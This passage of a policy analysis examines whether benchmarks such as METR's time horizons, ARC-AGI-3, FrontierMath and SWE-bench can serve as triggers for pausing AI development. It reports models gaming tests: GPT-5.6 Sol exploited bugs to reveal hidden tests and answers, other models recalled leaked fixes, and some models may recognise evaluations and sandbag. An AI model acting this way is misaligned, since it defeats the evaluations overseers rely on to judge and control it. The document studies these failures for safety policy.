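Anthropic's results suggest that a gap of this kind remained in spring 2026. On a test of how much Claude can speed up a small model's training code, the average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off on an unhelpful detour and asked models for a better next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the model's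 suggestion to the researcher's move 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had already been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The two tests use different units, so they can't show whether the gap is widening. Anthropic says that large gaps persist in choosing goals, though models released since then may have narrowed them.

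*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brookhaven National Laboratory, found similar unevenness in scientific creativity. It tested how many distinct ideas 30 versions of 19 models could give on 155 open-ended scientific questions. Scores correlated strongly (0.76) with scores on a similar test of general creativity, but this leaves more than 40% of the variation between models unexplained, and the two tests ranked the models differently. Stronger models were also more uneven from question to question. Part of this is probably arithmetic, since a model that gives few ideas on every question has little room to vary, and several of the models were already old when the study came out. Teams of different models also beat any single model, so a laboratory can use one model to fill another's gaps, and testing each model alone would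 miss this.

Other evidence of unevenness is less relevant to research automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, while scores on software benchmarks rise sharply. But a laboratory could automate most AI research without robots that can do household tasks.

The claim that unevenness averages out is more useful for forecasting than for deciding when to pause. An average over many tasks tends to rise smoothly because jumps on individual tasks come at different times, but research output isn't that kind of average. Gans and Goldfarb show that firms automate in discrete steps, sometimes several tasks at once, even when machine quality improves smoothly. Morris and colleagues suspect that a system with even capabilities would cause more abrupt change, because it might displace few workers until it became cheaper than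 they are and then replace them wholesale. If they are right, a single score would measure ability more accurately as capabilities became more even, but it would leave less time to act.

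## How quickly benchmarks stop being informative

Even a test that covered all the work that matters to AI research, in the right proportions, would be useful for only part of its life. While every model scores near zero, the test can't distinguish a weak model from one on the verge of succeeding. Once the best models score near 100%, it can't distinguish them from each other or from stronger models that follow, a state researchers call saturation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. (Language models drafted most of that report, and human researchers directed and fact-checked it.) Some of the hardest recent tests have saturated much sooner.

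### The informative window

The best score on a test, plotted against time, tends to trace an S: flat, then steep, then flat again. The logistic curve is a convenient formula for this shape:

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}.$$

Here $s$ is the share of tasks that the best model solves, $t_0$ is the month in which it solves half of them, and $k$ sets how steeply the score climbs. The score rises by $k\,s(1-s)$ a month, which is largest at 50% and approaches zero near 0% and 100%.

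Rearranging the formula gives $\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = k(t-t_0)$. The left-hand side, the log-odds of success, rises in a straight line, so the time between any two scores is the difference in their log-odds divided by $k$. For the stretch from 20% to 80%, where a test is most useful, the difference is $2\ln 4$, and

$$T_{20\to 80} = \frac{2\ln 4}{k} \approx \frac{2.77}{k}.$$

Two dated scores give a rough value of $k$. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in Epoch AI's very difficult FrontierMath benchmark, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The log-odds rose from −2.94 to 3.71 in 14 months, so $k$ is about 0.475 a month. At that rate, the climb from 20% to 80% took a little under six months, from roughly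 October 2025 to April 2026. Someone who ran the test only twice a year could have seen 19% on one test and 81% on the next.

Chance also matters most at the two ends of the curve. The score rises by 12 points a month at the midpoint, but by only one point a month at 97.6%. The set has 43 problems, each worth 2.3 points, so a month of progress near the top amounts to about half a problem. If each problem is an independent draw, the random error in a score is equivalent to about three weeks of progress at the midpoint and two months near the top.

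The July 2025 and September 2026 scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The correction probably has little effect on the length of the window. If the best model of July 2025 would have scored 10% on the corrected set instead of 5%, the climb from 20% to 80% would have taken six and a half months. A bigger weakness is that two data points are too few to establish whether the scores followed a logistic curve.

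ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve in full, allows a slightly better check because it has three dated scores. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026, 30.2% in late July (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% in early September (GPT-6 Astra). The log-odds rose by about 1.1 a month over the first interval and about 1.0 a month over the second, so a logistic curve fits well enough. On that curve, the climb from 20% to 80% takes about two and a half months. Astra's score changes a great deal with the test software, so the 62.7% comes from the standard software the foundation uses for comparisons.

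| Test | Start | Best result at the start | Latest result | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% on the corrected set, September 2026 | 14 months, saturated |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7%, September 2026 | Under 6 months, still usable |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks | January 2026 | Tasks of about 5 hours | 16 hours or more, May 2026 | Just over 3 months, at its ceiling |

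The tests that are most convenient as pause triggers may also stop being informative soonest. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, and AI laboratories have deliberately targeted them. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A pause rule that needs a clear, repeatable score will tend to rely on automatically graded tasks, which are also the easiest for developers to train on.

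A benchmark can stay informative for longer if it mixes trivial tasks with very hard ones. When all the tasks are about equally hard, models become able to do them at about the same time, so scores rise steeply. A mixed test produces a slower climb, but the meaning of its score depends on the mixture, and ten points in one part of the range may reflect a much larger gain in ability than ten points in another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI measurement in general has this problem. No measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius are for temperature.

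### METR's time horizon

METR replaced the benchmark score with a length of time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, from software chores that take a few seconds to research problems that take an expert a day, and measured each task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

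METR hires skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then runs a model six times on each task, has people check suspicious runs for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes that last step as a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. In a convenient form, the fitted chance that a model completes a task of length $t$ is

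$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its horizons on how long tasks take people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each task at its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of capable newcomers, and somebody who already knows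 a project would often need less.

Time horizons also vary by field. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. A threshold stated in hours therefore has to specify the kind of work.

These are some of the values from the past two years:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Published |
|---|---|---|
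| OpenAI o3 | About 110 minutes | April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | May 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | About a working week | November 2026, on a new set of tasks |

Measuring models by task length did not prevent saturation. Estimating the length at which a model succeeds half the time requires many tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in February that most of the tasks behind the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less. In January it had already expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The larger set was enough to measure Opus 4.5, but it remained adequate for only a few weeks.

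In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. The next month, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated task set and to the long tasks, which were few and more often had guessed human times. In April, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's time-horizon chart, which it called the most famous chart in AI, might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

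Five tasks are too few to measure a model's time horizon precisely. Even if a model solves all five, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it succeeds on such tasks more than about 55% of the time, so its horizon could be slightly over 16 hours or several months.

METR published a replacement on 20 November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than before. The working-week figure in the table is third-hand, taken from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits it to The Information.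 Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

A separate estimate gives a similar result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Naam, reproduces a calculation by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, that puts the best available models at tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived the figure from Anthropic's capabilities index rather than by testing models on long tasks. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the usual conversion from index points to hours relies on METR's earlier time horizons. Naam rejects the figure as a guide to real research work.

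### Disputed doubling times

A pause has to begin before the danger arrives, so the rate at which time horizons grow matters as much as their current level. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For models released since 2024, the estimate was 89 days. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November update.

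Much of this spread comes from the choice of years and tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines another possible source, the human completion times, which METR's original analysis treats as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would also bias the results. The source is one person's forum post, and AI wrote almost all of its code, though the code is public.

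Corrections to the horizons can go in either direction. ErnestScribbler calculates that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

A more basic objection is that a doubling of the time horizon may not be a fixed amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, but a trend line fitted through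 the whole series treats these tenfold increases as equal. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose close to linearly with the logarithm of human time. This gives some support to extrapolating from today's horizons, but the data stop far short of tasks that take months.

Changing the tasks also changes the scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old set and the January one. A doubling of the horizon on the old set corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one (a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39). That would mean no fixed factor could convert a threshold from one version to the other, but the evidence is thin because there are only seven models and the interval nearly includes 1. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from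 a simple shift would take about 31 models measured on both.

Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks that refresh monthly with new questions, along with test sets that developers never see. These measures would keep the tests informative, but a threshold of 60%, for example, would mean something different each month unless the designers ran many of the same models on successive versions.

### Halting at a two-month horizon

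The proposal to halt development once the 50% horizon reaches two months depends on all of this. Its proponent chose two months because a good researcher without AI needs about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. The proponent grants that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. The aim was to commit in advance to a concrete threshold and have an independent body, rather than the developer, judge whether it had been reached.

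Two months is about 330 working hours. From 16 hours, that is $\log_2(330/16) \approx 4.4$ doublings, and from a working week of 40 hours it is about 3.0. The date of the crossing then depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | From 16 hours in March 2026 | From 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | April 2027 | June 2027 |
| 3.6 months (November update) | July 2027 | August 2027 |
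| 131 days (models since 2023) | October 2027 | October 2027 |
| 196 days (whole series since 2019) | July 2028 | April 2028 |

The newer starting point narrows the range of dates from fifteen months to ten without moving the middle much. If the horizons are off by a factor of 2.3, every date shifts by 1.2 doublings, or more than four months at the November pace. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which is at the benchmark's ceiling, spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the same pace. A rule that halts development when the upper end of the interval crosses the threshold would take effect more than a year before one that waits for the lower end. The proposal does not specify which end to use, and that choice matters more than whether the threshold is two months or three.

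The January set of tasks could not detect the crossing. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours and a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, which corresponds to $\beta \approx 1$ in the formula above. With that slope, a model with a two-month horizon would succeed on 95% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a one-month horizon on 91%. Of the five longest tasks, the two models would solve 4.8 and 4.6 on average, and they would solve all five about 79% and 63% of the time, respectively. A perfect result would therefore do little to distinguish them.

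A suite that could distinguish a one-month horizon from a two-month horizon would need tasks near the two-month threshold. On tasks that take people two months, a model with a two-month horizon succeeds half the time and a model with a one-month horizon succeeds a third of the time. By the standard sample-size formula, reliably detecting that difference takes about 50 tasks. Having one person attempt each task once would take 16,500 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. METR understandably relies on estimates of human time for its longest tasks, but this makes the threshold an estimate too. If the estimates are 50% too long, a pause rule set at two months would trigger when the true horizon is only about six weeks.

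METR's procedures add further limits. An evaluation usually takes one to two weeks, a minor delay when horizons double every few months. A more serious limit is that METR does not promise to measure every model. By September 2026 it had not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems. No one else produces a comparable series to check METR's against. In Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's January set. A government that wrote the two-month rule into law would have to pay for the measurement, and ideally for a second organisation to repeat it.

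The basis for choosing two months is also weaker than it first appears. A two-month task on METR's scale takes a capable newcomer two months, but the argument for the threshold assumes a good researcher working in a familiar field, who might finish the same task in a few weeks. That would make the threshold too low for its stated purpose, which is a problem only for people who think halting early does harm.

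### Why passing a rule-out test proves little

A developer can try to show that a model has not crossed a capability threshold, instead of trying to detect when it does. Davidson's ten research tasks work this way, and so did the early company tests. Failing such a test is much stronger evidence that a model is below the threshold than passing is that the model has crossed it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is past the research-automation threshold. It gives the model an easy test that 99% of models past the threshold would pass, but that 70% of models short of it would pass as well. If the model fails, the probability that it is past the threshold drops to

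$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.01}{0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.8\%.$$

If the model passes, the probability rises only to about 26%. A pass leaves the developer about as uncertain as before, whereas a failure nearly settles the question. Under the first section's cost rule, with its example threshold of 10%, the developer would continue after a failure and stop after a pass, unless other evidence lowered the probability.

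The test is most useful while models below the threshold still fail it. It has to be easy enough that any model past the threshold would pass and hard enough that today's models fail, and the range of difficulty that meets both requirements shrinks as models improve. Making the test harder helps for a while, but eventually any test the current model fails is so hard that a dangerous model might fail it too, so failing is little evidence that a model is safe. For research automation, a test that hard would need tasks lasting weeks or months, with the costs worked out above.

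Anthropic's research tests reached this point. In the speed-up test described earlier, Claude went within a year from falling short of what a skilled person achieves in four to eight hours to far exceeding it. Anyone using the human figure as a threshold could have ruled out the capability in the spring of 2025 but not a year later. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document released with the model in February 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of its automated research evaluations. They no longer helped to rule out the automation of entry-level research, the lower of the company's two research thresholds at the time, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff instead. By November, METR's review of the company was relying on the growth of a whole index of benchmarks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its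 own development*.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to meet High, the lower of its thresholds for self-improvement, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol falls short. OpenAI could still argue that Astra was below Critical, its level for full automation, but it could no longer support this by showing that the model failed at the work of a mid-career engineer.

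OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. Failing a rule-out test is reassuring only if a dangerous model would almost certainly have passed, but a model that recognises the test could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the example above, if models past the threshold deliberately failed 30% of the time, they would pass as often as harmless ones. A failure would leave the probability that a model is past the threshold at 20%, where it was before the test.

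## Why one model can get several scores on one test

Models can recognise a test and underperform on it, but the people who run the test also raise or lower the score, often without meaning to, through choices that a threshold rarely mentions. Costa sets these choices out in an equation, which in slightly simplified form is

$$Y = h_v(\theta;\; p, r, j) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $Y$ is the score, $\theta$ the model's ability, $v$ the version of the test, $p$ the instructions and software around the model, $r$ the computing budget, $j$ the scoring procedure and $\varepsilon$ chance. People who write pause rules care about $\theta$, but testers observe only $Y$. If a rule halts development at a score of 80%, that score corresponds to one level of ability only while $v$, $p$, $r$ and $j$ stay the same.

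### The software around the model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To have it play a game or repair a program, testers wrap it in software called a harness, which passes it observations, carries out the actions it chooses and controls how much of the earlier exchange it sees at each step. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize published both results on the same day in September 2026.

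The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model gets all the information it needs to solve a game, but it must choose what to write in the notes that the harness carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of the conversation when it grows too long, which is called compaction. ARC Prize treats the Standard results as the "apples-to-apples" comparison between companies and believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter results measure how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it.

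ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The worst result with the adapter is 34 points above the best result without it. Reasoning effort matters a great deal on the Standard harness and hardly at all on the other. More effort does not always help, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. The better score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

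OpenAI had found the same effect with an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces).

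In the previous section's logistic curve for this test, the log-odds of the best score rose by about one a month. Changing the harness raised Astra's log-odds at maximum effort by 3.7, equivalent to about three and a half months of progress, and Sol's by 1.4, or about six weeks. These figures are approximate because the two comparisons used different sets of games and log-odds are unstable near 100%. Still, the two increases differ too much for a single correction to convert scores from one harness to the other.

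OpenAI argues that its settings measure its models more accurately because they match how people use them. ARC Prize needs a common interface to compare companies' models fairly. For a pause trigger, OpenAI's argument is stronger, because the danger depends on what a model can do in a laboratory whose staff will use the best software they have. Even a score of 99.9% on this test is little evidence of research ability, but a research benchmark run on a bare harness could understate a model's ability in the same way.

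### How to count a run that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its January set of software tasks and obtained three time horizons from one set of runs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

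| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts one task six times, succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards those runs and 83% if cheating counts as success. If it cheats all six times, the same three methods give 0%, no data and 100%. Discarding Sol's cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval for that estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

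Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The true figure probably lies between the two results, but 11.3 and 270 hours are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the pace of METR's November update. That is slightly more than the gap between a 16-hour horizon and the two-month horizon at which the LessWrong proposal would halt development. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

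METR did not endorse any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion seems reasonable, but METR reached it by setting aside the number that a simple pause rule would have used, and the other benchmark scores were shared by OpenAI, the company under test.

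### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change works. Before OpenAI released it in 2024, three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix, for example by requiring a function name that the problem never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

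That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve except by luck, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, so even a very capable model might never have reached a threshold of 85% without cheating. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. The bug reports and their fixes are public, and companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter from a project's release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem. For some tasks, each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and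 recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

By July OpenAI had withdrawn that recommendation as well. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Two reviews covered these tasks but not the other 445. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, and together they classed 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. In the other, five engineers per task, working separately, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken overall.

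The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points must have come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Models may have solved others by looking up the answer. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports an audit by Cursor, which makes AI coding software, that found Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix, in the project's history or on the web, in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings for this reason.

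Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath raised scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of 350, the 42% mentioned earlier. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, so more than a third of the tier was faulty. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. The benchmark therefore still largely works for comparing models, but a pause threshold depends on the level of the score, and the corrections moved every model closer to it.

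GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the Tier 4 problems on Epoch's usual software, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a web page that collects scores, lists 19.5% on the corrected set. The corrections may not explain the whole rise, because Epoch also increased the token budget tenfold in November 2025 and, in January 2026, gave GPT-5 Pro credit for a problem that a faulty grader had marked wrong. The same web page ranks GPT-5.5 Pro's uncorrected score of 39.6% among the corrected scores, and a regulator could easily make the same mistake.

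FrontierMath shows less sign of leaked answers, although OpenAI paid for its development and has access to many of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares scores on the problems OpenAI can see with scores on those Epoch holds back. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the visible problems and 55% of the held-back ones. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the visible problems and 42% of the held-back ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, so access could still have given the model a small advantage.

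### Reliability and budget

Even with sound tasks and an agreed scoring rule, a time horizon depends on how reliable the model has to be. On METR's curve from the previous section, with 50% horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$, the task length at which a model succeeds with probability $q$ is

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, about the value for Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 95% horizon is a nineteenth of it. At the November pace, a two-month threshold would therefore trigger about seven months (two doublings) later at 80% reliability than at 50%, and about 15 months later at 95%.

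The right success level depends on how easily a laboratory can check the work. If checking is easy and each attempt is independent, a model that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time. The 50% horizon is then a fair guide to its usefulness. Attempts are not fully independent, though, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks showed. If nobody can tell a good result from a bad one without redoing the work, as with some research, a 50% success rate is much less useful.

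The token budget also affects a model's score. Epoch gives a model up to a million tokens per FrontierMath problem and makes it submit an answer once it has used 660,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch raised the budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. Epoch gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's FrontierMath results for earlier models differed from its own: a more powerful harness, more computing power per problem, or a different subset of problems. A bad connection can also lower a score. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro, three of the 48 Tier 4 problems kept failing for technical reasons and Epoch marked them wrong, which could have lowered the model's score by six points.

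The number of attempts also affects the score. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems on each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. Publishing the best of several settings can also inflate a score. If six settings were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the highest of the six would be almost four points too high on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores that are "the maximum at any effort", which is a sensible way to show what a model can do but a poor match for a threshold based on single runs.

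### What a developer gains from a low score

Developers now usually want high scores because they help sell models. OpenAI's launch page for Astra puts its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote mentions that Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness, but Sol's figure came from the Standard one. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without that caveat. With both models on the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

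A pause rule would reverse the incentive to report high scores. If a score of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 obliged a developer to halt, OpenAI could correctly point out that ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair comparison, and that Astra was 17 points short of the threshold on that harness. A developer could also run the test at low effort, where Astra scored 17.5%, or choose a small token budget.

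METR's standard rule counts cheating runs as failures, so a model that cheats more gets a shorter time horizon. A developer close to a threshold would then have a reason not to train its model to stop cheating. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat, so whoever writes them has some influence over the result.

If horizons double every 3.6 months and a model is tested three months late, its developer's newest models may already have passed the threshold by a factor of 1.8. A rule that requires testing only before public release allows at least that much delay, because staff can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

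All this is a prediction from incentives. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, a company chose the conditions that raised its score, but a company under a pause rule might behave better than its incentives suggest. Using an outside tester does not fully remove the problem. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and says it changed none of its conclusions because of it. But METR also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

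### What a written rule would have to fix

A rule that halts development at a score has to specify the harness, and the safest choice is the strongest one available, including improvements by outsiders. The rule also needs a budget per task, which could be a multiple of what a person would cost for the same work, as in Anthropic's full-substitution threshold. It has to name the tester and let that tester publish without the developer's approval. Testing should take place a fixed number of days after training ends and before staff use the model for research.

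Scoring is harder to settle in advance. Anyone who thinks that halting too late is much worse than halting too early could always take the highest figure. For Sol, that was a time horizon of more than 270 hours, close to the two-month threshold of about 330 hours, even though METR judged the model to be roughly in line with its rivals. A better approach is to close the loophole and run the task again, as Cursor did with SWE-bench Pro. The new score measures honest work, so evaluators don't have to choose among three ways to count runs that exploited the loophole. But rerunning takes time, and a strong model may find another loophole.

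Even the most careful rule would not prevent every shift in scores. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified and faults still got through, so a new test will probably contain errors that are found only after the rule takes effect. Correcting them would move the threshold, and leaving them would keep a known mistake in the rule. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own safety scores. In an August update on its GPT-5.6 models, it cautions that results from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because graders, datasets and other details change.

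The harness is the most awkward problem, because developers keep improving it after they finish a model. If a pause rule freezes the harness, the score will fall further behind what the lab's staff can get from the same model. If the rule allows the newest harness, a model can cross the threshold without further training. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, and a rule that tested each model only once, at the end of training, would have missed the increase.

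## From research-engineering tests to real research

If a rule fixed the harness, the budget and the scoring, a benchmark score would cleanly measure how well a model does the tasks on one test. But those tasks stand in for the work of a whole laboratory, so the score is useful for triggering a pause only to the extent that success on the test predicts success at the real work, a relationship usually called transfer. Direct evidence on transfer comes from randomised trials, code reviews and companies' records of their own work, and much of it concerns models that were at least a year old by late 2026.

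### What the tests contain

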